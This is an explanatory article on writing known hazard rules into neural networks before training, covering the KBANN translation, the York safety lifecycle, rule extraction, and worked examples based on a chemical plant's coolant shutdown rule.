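# Inserting rules about known hazards into neural networks before training

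## What does it mean to give a network hazard knowledge before training?

Rule insertion is a machine learning technique in which engineers set a neural network's structure and starting values so that it follows given if-then rules before it has seen any data. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin developed a version of it around 1990 to improve accuracy. In the early 2000s, some safety engineers proposed using it to build in what people already know about a system's dangers. They would write this knowledge down, insert it into the network, train the network to learn the rest, and then translate the trained network back into rules that a person can inspect. If this worked well enough, engineers could use networks for jobs in which a wrong output can injure someone. Most of the direct experiments used small networks, so applying their results to today's very large ones is an extrapolation.

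### Weights, activations and training steps

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds one number, its activation. Input units take theirs from outside, for instance from sensors; output units give the network's answer; hidden units sit in between. Every connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly the activation of one unit pushes another up or down. Every unit also has a bias, which works as a threshold. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, write the calculation for a single unit like this:

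net input = sum of (weight × activation) over all incoming connections

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(net input − bias))

When the net input is well above the bias, the activation is close to 1, and when it is well below, the activation is close to 0. (Many texts add the bias instead of subtracting it, which only flips its sign.)

Training adjusts the network's weights and biases. Suppose a unit has one incoming connection with weight 2, a bias of 1, and an input whose activation is 1. The unit's activation is about 0.73. If the target in the training example is 1, the error is 0.27. A simple training step changes the weight by the product of the error, the input's activation, and a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 2 to about 2.03, the bias falls from 1 to about 0.97, and the unit's activation for the same input rises to 0.74. Training repeats such steps many thousands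 of times over many examples. In a network with hidden units, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

If the input's activation had been 0, the weight would not have changed. This matters for safety because weights change only in response to training examples. If no example covers a situation, the network's behaviour there is whatever the starting weights and the other examples happen to produce.

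### Rules and hazards

A symbolic rule is a statement with conditions and a conclusion, written in words or logical symbols. For example, an engineer could give a network that controls a plant with a heated vessel and a coolant circuit the rule "if the temperature is high and coolant is not flowing, shut down". The rules that Towell and Shavlik use have this form, with one or more conditions joined by "and" and a single conclusion. Each condition is either true or false, and the conclusion of one rule can serve as a condition in another. A plant engineer can read, dispute and correct the coolant rule without seeing the network. The engineer could not do the same with a single weight of 2.03, because an ordinary network spreads what it has learned over all its weights.

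Engineers use "hazard" in a fairly narrow sense. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, define it as a situation that is potentially dangerous to people, society or the environment. Damage to property usually counts as well. For example, a hot vessel without coolant is a hazard, and the vessel bursting is an accident that may follow. A network that fails to order a shutdown lets the hazard continue, even though it didn't create it. A hazard rule is an if-then statement that names a hazardous condition and the output that the condition requires or forbids.

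The coolant rule doesn't specify most of what the controller must do, such as how much heat to apply while coolant flows normally or how to respond to a slow drift in pressure. Engineers want the network to learn these things from data.

### Why data may not teach the rule

Learning the shutdown from data is difficult because dangerous situations are rare in the records of any competently run plant. Operators notice the failing pump and turn down the heat before high temperature and loss of coolant coincide, and nobody wants to run a hot vessel without coolant to collect examples. Suppose a log holds a million readings, of which twenty show high temperature without coolant. A network that never shuts the plant down in those twenty cases can still give the right answer on 99.998% of the log. Towell and Shavlik note more generally that even a large set of examples may represent small groups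 of exceptions very poorly or not at all, which can make uncommon cases very hard to handle correctly.

A network can also learn the wrong association from records. If most of the logged shutdowns were for planned maintenance, training may tie the shutdown output to the hours of operation since the last service, which fits the log well but has nothing to do with coolant.

A rule avoids this problem because it covers a whole region of situations in one statement. Each training example shows one combination of readings, whereas the coolant rule applies whenever its two conditions hold, whatever the other sensors' readings are. Towell and Shavlik note that rules can refer to arbitrarily small regions of the space of possible inputs, and so reduce what the network has to learn about uncommon cases from examples.

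A hazard's rarity alone doesn't justify using rules, because engineers can instead simulate the dry vessel thousands of times and train on the results, or give more weight to the few risky examples they have. Simulation might well be enough for a hazard this simple, if the simulator gets the physics right. Rules also cover only the hazards that somebody has thought of, and Towell and Shavlik consider complete and correct rule sets extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve for most real tasks.

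A more basic objection is that anyone who can write the coolant rule in one line can also program it in one line and attach it to the plant as an external monitor, a separate component that overrides the network when the two conditions hold. *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) treats external supervision and hardening the network itself as different and possibly complementary strategies. A conventionally engineered supervisor takes the network off the safety-critical path, but it is difficult to design one that doesn't reduce the performance of the whole system. Rule insertion belongs to the other strategy, which is to engineer the network so that it can be part of a safety-critical function. It is most attractive where the known rules are only approximately right and need adjusting to data, but that is also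 where it is hardest to be sure what the adjustment will do.

### Insert, train, extract

*Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) describes the method as a three-stage cycle. Insertion turns symbolic information into a network, setting part of its layout and its starting weights. Refinement trains that network on examples, usually with backpropagation. Extraction derives symbolic rules from the trained network. Shavlik points out that researchers can study the stages separately, and many have, for example by extracting rules from networks that had none inserted.

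For the plant controller, engineers would first write the coolant rule, and a translation algorithm would build units and weights that carry it out. At this point the network would order a shutdown in exactly the cases the rule covers and give no useful output on anything else. Training on plant records would then adjust the weights, including the ones that carry the rule. Finally, an extraction algorithm would list if-then rules that describe what the trained network does, and the engineers would look for the coolant rule in that list.

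The Wisconsin researchers designed this cycle assuming that the inserted rules would be partly wrong. In an earlier paper, Towell and Shavlik describe it as a chain of three links and state that the inserted knowledge "need be neither complete nor correct". Training is supposed to correct it. This is plainly an advantage for finding genes in DNA, one of their test problems, because a biologist's rule of thumb should be corrected when it doesn't fit the sequences.

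It is much less clear that training should be allowed to revise a hazard rule. The plant log contains almost no cases in which the coolant rule matters, and some of those few may be mislabelled. Unless engineers build in a distinction, training treats a rule that exists to prevent an explosion the same way as a rule of thumb. The revisions that let the method improve approximate knowledge therefore also put hazard knowledge at risk.

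In *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, Elsarrar (2019) describes a procedure that converts an expert's knowledge, written as if-then rules and checked by a person, into the starting structure of a small network. Elsarrar trained the network with and without the inserted rules and then extracted rules from it. She measured the accuracy of the network, the accuracy of the extracted rules, and their fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which they agreed with the network. Inserting rules could raise accuracy. The extracted rules refined the inserted ones, which Elsarrar counts as a success because the network had improved on the expert. However, this also means that the expert's rules did not come through training unchanged. The data were a standard set of flower measurements and a collection of social science data, so the changes posed no danger.

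### Inserted, retained, impossible to violate

Much of the confusion about this method comes from running together three different claims about a rule.

The claim that a rule was inserted is about the network before training, and it is easy to check. The coolant rule has two true-or-false conditions, so a network that contains only this rule can be checked by trying four cases. For rules in general, Towell and Shavlik's translation is meant to guarantee that the networks it creates classify every case as the rules do.

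A rule is retained if it is still in the network after training, and it can be retained only in part. Training might leave the rule unchanged, erase it, or change it into something close, such as "if the temperature is high and coolant is not flowing and pressure is rising, shut down". If pressure was rising in every recorded emergency, this version fits the log just as well, but it fails to trigger a shutdown when the pressure sensor sticks and shows no rise. Kurd and Kelly list the forgetting of earlier data during backpropagation as one of the problems that a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) has to overcome. One of their criteria is that learning must not make a previously valid output flawed.

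The claim that the network cannot violate a rule is much stronger. It covers every possible input, including untested ones, and if the network keeps learning in use, it also covers every set of weights that learning could reach. Penalizing the network during training for breaking the coolant rule is a soft constraint, which makes violations less common but still possible. A hard constraint would be built into the network and force the shutdown output on whenever both conditions hold, whatever the weights are. A mathematical proof that one fixed set of weights obeys the rule on all inputs is an intermediate case. It is very useful for a network that has stopped learning, but it no longer applies after another training step.

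Good evidence for one of these claims may not support another. A network can lose a perfectly inserted rule during training, and a network that obeyed the rule in ten thousand tests may still break it in the next case.

### Where the idea came from

*Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier, 1990) presented an early form of the Wisconsin method, KBANN. By 1994 Shavlik could point to several groups whose knowledge-based networks trained faster than standard ones and did better on new examples. Applications included gene finding, protein folding and the control of a simple chemical plant. The knowledge in the chemical plant network took the form of mathematical equations, so it is less similar to the coolant example than it sounds. The reported gains were in learning and accuracy, which don't directly show whether a particular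 safety rule survives.

The safety argument came from separate research. Zeshan Kurd began studying networks for safety-critical systems at the University of York in 2002. He and Tim Kelly observed that industry mostly confined networks to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing argument for their safety. In *Safety Lifecycle for Developing Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly (2003) proposed a development process for producing such an argument. At about the same time, NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility contracted the Institute for Scientific Research, in West Virginia, to study how to check adaptive systems. Brian Taylor's book *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (2005) collects the early research from that project. Adaptive flight control was a pressing case. In *Rule Extraction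 From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) extracted rules from a type of network that engineers had used for it.

Adler and colleagues give a rough measure of how much of the wider safety literature took up these ideas. In September 2018 they searched one database of peer-reviewed papers and found 885 candidates. They narrowed these to 185 by title and abstract, then to 43 by reading the full texts, though they dropped 28 papers only because they couldn't obtain the text. They also excluded systems with a separate safety channel, reasoning that the network's failures are then not safety-critical. From the 43 papers they drew ten recurring challenges and 54 methods for "hardening" networks, meaning engineering them to be fit for safety-critical use.

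They call Shavlik's insertion "rule initialization", which means giving the network a starting point from which it can adapt, to improve confidence in its behaviour. They reserve "rule insertion" for repeatedly inserting rules, during operation or offline, to steer a changing network back towards a desired way of working. They list rule extraction separately, as a way to validate a network against its requirements.

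Adler and colleagues cite five papers for rule extraction, three for their version of rule insertion, and one for rule initialization. That one paper, *Verification and validation of neural networks: a sampling of research in progress* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003), is itself a survey. These counts reflect only how much attention each method received, since whether any of the 54 methods works well enough was outside the scope of the study. Still, a single survey paper is little to cite for an idea that was by then almost thirty years old.

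## How are known hazards turned into rules?

The Wisconsin cycle starts with existing rules. It doesn't check whether those rules cover the ways a system could injure people, and for finding genes it doesn't need to. The York researchers kept the cycle and built hazard analysis around it, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Safety engineers were using hazard analysis on industrial plants and conventional software long before anyone tried it on neural networks. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) describes the combined process, from the first requirements to a network that still learns in use.

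### From requirements to rules

The lifecycle has three levels. People read and write rules at the symbolic level, and training changes weights at the neural learning level. The translation level, where rules are inserted and extracted, connects the two. A project goes from rules to network and back twice, so the lifecycle diagram is shaped like a W.

Engineers do most of the hazard analysis on symbolic rules, so the lifecycle depends heavily on translating rules into the network and the network back into rules. If the extracted rules misdescribe the network, the engineers are not analysing the network they will install.

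The initial requirements are deliberately incomplete. Conventional software projects aim for complete requirements, but people usually choose a neural network because nobody can write them. Kurd, Kelly and Austin criticize an earlier lifecycle for neural networks because it required a complete specification at the start. For the plant controller, the requirements might be to keep the vessel near a target temperature and to shut down before the vessel becomes dangerous, with no formula for how much heat to apply.

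Domain experts then write what they know as logical rules, which are converted into a form that the insertion algorithm accepts. This conversion involves decisions. For example, an expert might refer to a "high" temperature, but the rule needs a condition that is either true or false, so someone has to choose a threshold, such as 180 °C. If the threshold is ten degrees too high, the rule will trigger too late even if it was inserted perfectly.

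Engineers carry out two kinds of hazard analysis before inserting rules into the network. In preliminary hazard identification, they treat the controller as a black box and list what could go wrong in the plant around it, drawing on experts, data and checklists from similar systems. In functional hazard analysis, they examine how each rule could lead to a hazard and how critical that hazard is. They can then add rules that prevent specific hazards and identify areas where the network will need extra training examples. A hazard rule may therefore come from an expert's experience or from an analyst who noticed that no existing rule covered a particular failure.

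### Analysing the coolant controller

Kurd and Kelly point to two established methods for finding such failures. In function failure analysis, engineers take each function of the system and consider what happens if the system doesn't provide it or provides it incorrectly. They then work out the effects and change the design. In a software hazard and operability study, they apply a list of guide words (typically "no", "more" or "late") to each part of the system, which prompts them to consider variations they would otherwise have missed. The chemical industry already relies on the original, non-software version. Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) note in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* that a plant must have such a study before it starts operating and must update it every few years.

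Applied to the shutdown function, the two methods might produce something like this:

| Failure | What happens | Hazard rule | What the network must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted shutdown | The vessel is hot, coolant has stopped, and the controller keeps heating | If the temperature is high and coolant is not flowing, shut down | Temperature, coolant flow |
| Wrong shutdown | The controller stops the coolant pump along with the heater, and the hot vessel loses its cooling | If the temperature is high, keep the coolant pump running | Temperature |
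| Late shutdown | The controller waits for a high temperature, and by then the reaction is out of control | If coolant is not flowing and the temperature is rising, shut down | Coolant flow, change in temperature over time |

A rule that triggers late is a serious problem when the reaction in the vessel releases heat. Amblard and colleagues describe thermal runaway, in which a lack of cooling speeds up the reaction, the faster reaction releases more heat, and eventually the process can no longer be controlled. The original coolant rule could trigger after that point. A rule about rising temperature can trigger earlier, but only if the network receives the rate of change or an earlier reading to compare with the current one.

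Some shutdowns come late for reasons unrelated to the rules. Kurd, Kelly and Austin also consider a network that grows during learning until it responds too slowly or runs out of memory. Hazard rules can't fix this, so engineers have to limit the network's size or show that it still responds in time.

The table also leaves out needless shutdowns. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues name omission (a missing output) and commission (an output that should not have occurred) as failures that any adaptive controller has to address. Shutting down the chemical plant needlessly mostly loses production, but shutting down an aircraft engine needlessly is itself a hazard, so the same analysis would produce different rules for the engine.

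### Two phases of learning

Dynamic learning follows insertion. In this stage, training refines the rules and can add new ones, and it may change the network's structure, for example by adding hidden units to carry a new rule. Between epochs (passes through the training data), engineers extract the current rules and check them for hazards, which the York researchers call preliminary system safety assessment. If they find that the shutdown rule now also requires rising pressure, they can correct it by hand. They can also devise new training examples, such as simulated emergencies with a stuck pressure sensor, and continue training.

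This is a lot of work for people to do in the middle of training, though it seems feasible for a network with a few dozen rules. If a network yields thousands of rules, engineers would probably have to limit themselves to those that the earlier analysis marked as critical.

When dynamic learning ends, the engineers extract the rules again and carry out a second functional hazard analysis. This time they work out how each rule may change once the network is in service. For a Wisconsin-type network, they examine the effects of adding, removing or inverting a rule's conditions. For the bounded fuzzy network that the York researchers developed later, they instead analyse how far the numbers in a rule may change.

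Some changes to the coolant rule are more dangerous than others. If learning removes the condition about coolant, the plant shuts down whenever the vessel is hot. This causes unnecessary shutdowns, but the plant still shuts down in every case that the original rule covered. If learning adds a condition, some of those cases no longer trigger a shutdown. If learning inverts the coolant condition, so that the rule triggers only when coolant is flowing, the controller misses all of them. The engineers could therefore let learning remove conditions but not add or invert them.

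The pattern is reversed for a rule that grants permission, such as "if the vessel is cool and coolant is flowing, allow a restart". Removing a condition from this rule is dangerous, while adding one only delays some restarts. So engineers can't use a single policy on adding or removing conditions for the whole rule set, and they need to know what each rule is for as well as what it contains.

The permitted changes become constraints on static learning, the second phase. It may adjust the rules within these limits but may not change the network's structure, which is why the authors consider it suitable for a network in use. Engineers can extract the rules at any time during this phase to see how they have changed.

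Kurd, Kelly and Austin outline these analyses but don't report a trial of them. An earlier paper, *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005), works through the lifecycle for a jet engine, with results from a computer model of the engine. This example makes the process more concrete, but Kurd and Kelly were applying a process they had helped design, and a simulated engine includes only the behaviour that somebody has modelled.

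### The safety criteria and "partial but safe"

The lifecycle is supposed to supply evidence for a set of safety criteria, which the York researchers label G2 to G5. (G1 is the overall claim that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function.)

- G2 concerns the function that the network computes. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly required a "correct" mapping from inputs to outputs. The 2007 version requires a "safe" one, meaning that engineers have controlled the hazards associated with it.
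- G3 requires the network's observable behaviour to be predictable and repeatable, including while it learns. Weights may change as long as safe outputs stay safe.
- G4 requires the network to tolerate faults in its inputs. Kurd and Kelly treat this as optional, since some applications can guarantee good inputs by other means.
- G5 requires that the network produce no hazardous output, whatever the quality of its input.

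Rule insertion and extraction mainly serve G2 and G3. Readable rules let engineers analyse the function itself instead of sampling its outputs, and the authors hope to control learning with the two-phase scheme. They expect hazard analysis to help with the other criteria too, for instance by revealing input regions that no rule covers. But for G4 and G5 they also suggest components around the network, such as a gate that admits only valid inputs or a monitor that bounds the output.

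If a broken flow meter reports normal flow when there is none, the condition "coolant is not flowing" evaluates to false, and the network can follow the coolant rule perfectly while the vessel overheats. Engineers could insert another rule that compares the meter's reading with the pump's power consumption, but they would have to anticipate this failure first.

Engineers may be unable to show that a network has learned everything it was designed to do, so the York researchers Kurd, Kelly and Austin propose certifying a "partial-but-safe" function. For example, a controller might regulate heat well in ordinary operation and shut down when coolant fails, but respond poorly to slow drifts in pressure. It could still be certified if those poor responses are inefficient but safe.

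This relaxation is sensible but narrower than the phrase suggests. The network may learn only part of the task, which the authors call realistic provided that engineers have identified and mitigated all hazards for the partial function. This is difficult in practice because a network produces an output for every input, including inputs outside the part it has learned. A program with a missing case can stop and raise an error, whereas a network will set the heater to some value. Engineers therefore need to show that the network's behaviour outside the learned part is harmless, or keep such inputs away from it.

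### What the rules leave out

A hazard rule can use only quantities that the network receives as inputs or represents with dedicated units. A dedicated unit can stand for an intermediate concept, such as "coolant is not flowing", which other rules define from a flow meter and the state of the pump, but these definitions must ultimately be based on the network's inputs. Amblard and colleagues note that sensors in industrial processes typically measure temperature, pressure, fluid level and sometimes flow rate, but not the composition of the gas at the source. In such a plant, an expert who knows that a missing gas is dangerous can't write a rule about the gas directly and has to base the rule on signs further downstream.

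The gap is much wider for a robot that uses a camera, because its inputs are pixels and no pixel corresponds to "the container is open". *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) presents a system that learns to recognize the conditions in safety rules from raw observations, with the rules themselves supplied in advance. Rules can then refer to far more things, but a rule is only as reliable as the learned recognition, and an engineer can't tell from reading the rule when the recognition fails.

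Experts can also write rules that are wrong, or that hold only in the conditions they had in mind. In a jet engine example from Kurd and colleagues, the objectives for expected conditions include a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C and a surge margin of 6.6%. The surge margin measures how far the engine is from an airflow instability that can destroy it. If the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision, the temperature objective rises to 1,730 °C and the surge margin objective falls to 1%. A rule that reduces fuel whenever the blades exceed 813 °C protects the engine on an ordinary flight, but could prevent the pilot from avoiding the collision.

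An engineer could add an exception for collisions. However, Kurd and colleagues argue that limits fixed before deployment can suddenly become invalid in unexpected conditions. They also concede that deriving such limits is impractical for safety engineers when a controller has several inputs, although the same group had earlier proposed deriving them by hazard analysis.

They also distinguish unexpected conditions from unknown ones. Overheated turbine blades are unexpected because regular maintenance should prevent them, but engineers can foresee the problem and prepare a rule for it. Engineers can't write rules for unknown hazards, and even their later proposal, in which the system manages risk while it runs, assumes a list of hazards that is meant to be complete. Guide words make the list longer and better, but they don't show when it is complete.

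### Learning rules from accidents and simulations

Recent projects try to rely less on experts by learning safety rules from data. They address the same need as the first half of the York lifecycle, but they produce a list of rules for a separate program to evaluate instead of writing the rules into a network's weights.

*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learned rules about runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on or near a runway where it endangers another. A large language model extracted facts from accident and incident reports, such as which aircraft was landing and on which runway. A model that interprets images did the same for pictures of routine airport traffic, which served as examples of safe situations. Popper, a rule-learning program, then searched for if-then rules that matched the reported events but none of the routine scenes.

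Because the extracted facts contain mistakes, Wang and colleagues filter them. They pair each report with one routine scene and discard the pair if Popper finds no rules that fit it. They then merge the remaining pairs one at a time, dropping examples that prevent a single rule set from fitting everything accepted so far. Finally, they delete any rule that covers less than a fifth as many accidents as the best-supported rule.

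This method produced 15 rules from 300 reports. One rule flags a collision risk when an aircraft crosses a runway on which another is landing. Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 28 real and 10 constructed scenarios, which contained 44 incursions and 44 safe cases. The rules caught 39 of the incursions (88.6%) and raised no false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.0%, compared with 70.4% for rules that the language model GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports and 50.8% for rules from a single run of Popper without the filtering. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may write better rules than it did.

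The rules caught far more of the incursions when they were based on more reports. With only ten reports, they caught 36.4%. The method therefore looks more promising for aviation, which has a large archive of reports, than for a plant that has had only two accidents.

The filtering also favors avoiding false alarms over catching every accident. Wang and colleagues prove that their final rules never flag an accepted safe example, but after the last deletion step they can no longer guarantee that the rules cover every accepted accident. A rule with little support may reflect an extraction error, which the deletion is meant to remove, or it may describe a rare kind of accident, and the program can't distinguish the two. For a shutdown rule, an engineer would usually prefer a guarantee that every accepted accident is covered, even if that means some false alarms.

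Rules learned from data are also limited by the terms available to them. Popper builds its rules from 13 predicates, or basic terms, that experts supplied. These describe where aircraft are, what they are doing and how runways relate to each other, but not speed, visibility or permission from air traffic control. They also don't represent time, which the authors acknowledge as a limitation, so no rule built from them could describe anything like the late shutdown. The vocabulary doesn't explain the five misses, though, because the authors wrote a rule set by hand in the same terms to check their test cases, and it classified every case correctly.

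*On Neuro-Symbolic AI for Abnormal Event Detection in Process Safety* (Amblard, Russo and Sin, 2025) surveys systems that combine neural networks with logical rules and proposes a research plan, but reports no experiments. The anomaly detection systems it reviews use rules in several ways. One trains a network with logical rules as soft constraints. Another applies handwritten rules to a network's output when the network's confidence is too low to identify a single type of fault. Neither system inserts rules into the network before training.

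In 2026, Amblard, Groll and colleagues carried out part of that plan for a process that turns ethylene into ethylene oxide. They wanted to use real failures but found no accident report with detailed process data, not even for a 2023 release of over 14 tonnes of ethylene oxide in the United States. So they simulated each failure 125 times and had a program learn rules that identify the failure from sensor readings.

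They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of one failure from the others. On six failures that no single sensor reveals directly, the rules averaged 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a small neural network and 0.89 for the best of four other standard methods. But when every method received all the recorded variables, including ones that a real plant wouldn't measure, three of the others scored 0.97 and the rules 0.94. Timing made a larger difference, with rules averaging 0.81 when learned from readings two seconds after the failure and 0.98 after twenty seconds. An engineer who wants to prevent late shutdowns therefore has to accept less certain rules.

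One of the learned rules covers a cooling problem much like the one in the plant example. It identifies a stuck cooling-water valve when the measured temperature is between 165 and 166 °C. The narrow range probably helps to distinguish this failure from the others in the simulation, and the authors attribute the limits of such rules to the small set of failures they used. The rule would be dangerous as a hazard rule because it would stop applying if the vessel heated up to 170 °C. An engineer would have to notice this during functional hazard analysis and remove the upper limit before inserting the rule into a controller.

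## How is a rule written into a network's weights?

Once engineers have corrected their list of hazard rules, a translation algorithm turns each rule into units, weights and biases. The best-known algorithm of this kind is part of KBANN, the Wisconsin method. Towell and Shavlik credit McCulloch and Pitts, and Kleene, with translating rules into units that switch on or off at a threshold. They describe their own contribution as training the resulting networks.

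### The coolant rule as a single unit

In KBANN, every condition of a rule gets a weight of the same size, w. The weight is +w if the condition has to be true and −w if it has to be false. The unit's bias is

bias = (P − ½) × w

where P is the number of conditions that have to be true. Towell and Shavlik commonly use w = 4, because that value worked well in their experiments.

For the coolant rule, suppose one input has an activation of 1 when the temperature is high, and another has an activation of 1 when coolant is flowing. The rule requires a high temperature and no coolant flow, so the weights are +4 and −4. Only one condition has to be true, so P is 1 and the bias is 2 (or −2 in texts that add it). The shutdown unit then gives these outputs:

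| Temperature high? | Coolant flowing? | Net input − bias | Shutdown output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4 − 0 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 − 4 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| No | No | 0 − 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 0 − 4 − 2 = −6 | 0.002 |

If the plant shuts down whenever the output is above 0.5, the result matches the rule in all four cases. The formula works for any number of true-or-false conditions. When they all hold, the net input is P × w, and each condition that fails lowers it by w. The bias is w/2 below that maximum, so one failed condition keeps the unit off.

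Engineers could instead supply an input that is 1 when coolant is *not* flowing. Both weights would then be +4 and the bias 6, and the four outputs would be the same as before. But the choice of input affects safety if the flow meter loses power and its input drops to 0. With the original input, the network would respond as if coolant had stopped and shut down a hot vessel. With the alternative, 0 means normal flow, so the network would keep heating the vessel.

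The same arithmetic works for rules that require a minimum number of conditions to hold. Towell and Shavlik's gene-finding rules include one that requires at least six of ten positions in a DNA sequence to match a pattern. In the plant, a rule might require at least two of three thermometers to read high, so that one faulty thermometer can't determine the result by itself. With three weights of 4 and a bias of 6, the output is 0.88 for two high readings and 0.12 for one.

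A larger w pushes the unit's outputs closer to 0 or 1. With w = 8, the outputs nearest to the 0.5 threshold are 0.98 and 0.02, compared with 0.88 and 0.12 for w = 4. But a larger w also makes the rule harder to change, because backpropagation passes an error back through a unit in proportion to activation × (1 − activation). This product is 0.105 for an activation of 0.88 and only 0.018 for 0.98. Towell and Shavlik had this problem even with w = 4. Their networks started with outputs close to 0 or 1, and standard training barely changed those outputs when they were wrong, so they switched to cross-entropy, an error measure that penalizes such mistakes much more heavily. An engineer might want a hazard rule to keep some of this resistance to change.

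### From a rule set to a network

For a whole rule set, KBANN's translation has seven steps:

1. Rewrite the rules. If several rules share a conclusion, give each of them that has more than one condition an intermediate conclusion of its own.
2. Create a unit for every input condition and every conclusion, and set the weights and biases. A unit for an "and" rule follows the formula above. A unit that any one of several rules can switch on (an "or") has weights of w and a bias of w/2.
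3. Number every unit by its level, which is the length of the longest path from it back to an input.
4. If the user asks for them, add hidden units at chosen levels, so that the network can learn concepts that the rules don't mention.
5. Add input units for measurements that an expert considers relevant but that no rule uses.
6. Connect every unit to all units one level above it, giving the new links a weight of zero.
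7. Add a tiny random number to every weight and bias.

The rewriting is necessary because a single unit can't represent two "and" rules joined by "or". Suppose the plant must also shut down if the pressure is high and the relief valve is closed. If all four conditions fed the shutdown unit directly, the weights for high temperature and missing coolant would have to total more than the bias, and so would the weights for high pressure and a closed valve, so all four would total more than twice the bias. But high temperature and high pressure alone must not trigger a shutdown, and neither must missing coolant and a closed valve. The same four weights would therefore have to total less than twice the bias, which is impossible. KBANN avoids this by giving each rule its own hidden unit and connecting both to a shutdown unit that works as an "or".

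Steps 4 to 6 let training add knowledge that the rules lack, but they also let it damage a rule. Suppose no rule uses the plant's sensor for rising pressure. Step 5 gives the sensor an input unit, and step 6 links that input to the hidden unit that carries the coolant rule. The link has no effect at first. If training later raises the link's weight to 4 and the hidden unit's bias to 6, the hidden unit turns on only when pressure is rising, temperature is high and coolant is missing. This is the dangerous version of the rule that fails when the pressure sensor sticks.

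The random numbers in step 7 are too small to affect the network's output before training, but they give the added hidden units different starting weights. If two of these units started with identical weights, training would change both in the same way, and they could never learn different things.

### How large the weights have to be

When w is 4, a hidden unit that should be on has an activation of about 0.88, and one that should be off can have an activation of 0.12. These errors add up in the next unit. Suppose five hazard rules can each trigger a shutdown, and each is one condition short of being met. The five hidden units together give the shutdown unit a net input of 5 × 4 × 0.12, or about 2.4. This exceeds the unit's bias of 2, so its output is 0.59 and the plant shuts down even though none of the rules is met.

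A unit that represents an "and" can also output too low a value when all its conditions are true. If a rule has five conditions, and each is itself the conclusion of another rule with an activation of 0.88, the unit's output is only 0.40 when all five hold, and the plant would not shut down when it should.

Towell and Shavlik argue intuitively that their translation is correct and refer to full proofs elsewhere. The argument assumes that true conditions have activations near 1 and false ones near 0. When a unit's inputs come from first-level hidden units, w = 4 is enough for up to four inputs and w = 8 for up to 27. In deeper chains of rules, activations can move further from 1 and 0 at every level. An engineer should therefore calculate w from the rule set instead of using the usual value.

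C-IL2P, a system that Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published in 1999, does this calculation as part of the translation. It accepts logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules whose conditions may be negated. Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022), in *On the Design of PSyKI*, group it with KBANN among the methods that build rules into a network's structure. Activations in C-IL2P range from −1 to 1. The designer chooses a margin A, so that an activation above A counts as true and one below −A counts as false. Let k be the largest number of conditions in any rule, or the largest number of rules that share a conclusion, whichever is greater. The margin and the weight W then have to satisfy two inequalities (for the standard steepness of the activation curve):

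A > (k − 1) / (k + 1)

W ≥ 2 × ln((1 + A) / (1 − A)) / (k × (A − 1) + A + 1)

With a margin this large, k conditions that are only just true still add up to more than k − 1 fully true conditions and one that is only just false. The weight is large enough for the unit's own output to clear the margin too, which makes that output a reliable input to the next unit. A rule set with k = 2 and a margin of 0.5 requires a weight of at least 4.4, and one with k = 5 and a margin of 0.8 requires at least 5.5.

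C-IL2P gives every rule one unit in a single hidden layer. One pass through the network applies each rule once to the current facts. To follow chains of rules, the network feeds its conclusions back to the inputs and repeats the pass. Each pass provably yields the same conclusions as the logic program, as long as the weights stay within the limits.

### Rules about sequences

Some hazards depend on the order of events. A single reading without coolant flow may be a glitch, so engineers might prefer to shut down only after two such readings in a row. A network that responds only to the current inputs can't follow this rule unless it receives the previous reading as an extra input. A recurrent network can follow it without that extra input because it feeds activations from one step into the next.

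Engineers can write such a rule as a finite automaton, which is a list of states together with the next state for each possible input. The two-readings rule needs three states:

- In the normal state, a reading without flow leads to the warning state.
- In the warning state, another reading without flow leads to the shutdown state, and a reading with flow leads back to normal.
- The shutdown state leads only to itself, so the plant stays off until somebody resets it.

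*Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules in Dynamically Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles and Omlin, 1993) discusses how to insert such rules and check them afterwards. *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sigmoid Discriminants* (Omlin and Giles, 1994) describes an encoding for second-order networks, where a weight applies to the product of two activations, one from a state unit and one from an input. A weight can therefore stand for a single transition, such as the one for "warning state and no flow".

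The automaton above needs one unit per state. For each transition, the designer sets a weight of +H, where H is the rule strength, to switch on the next state's unit. If the state changes, a weight of −H switches off the old state's unit. Any of several transitions may lead to the same state, so each state unit has a bias of H/2, just as an "or" in KBANN has a bias of w/2.

With H = 8, the encoding works well. After one reading without flow, the warning unit's activation is 0.98 and the shutdown unit's is 0.02. After a second such reading, the shutdown unit's activation rises to 0.98. If flow returns after the first reading, the normal unit switches back on.

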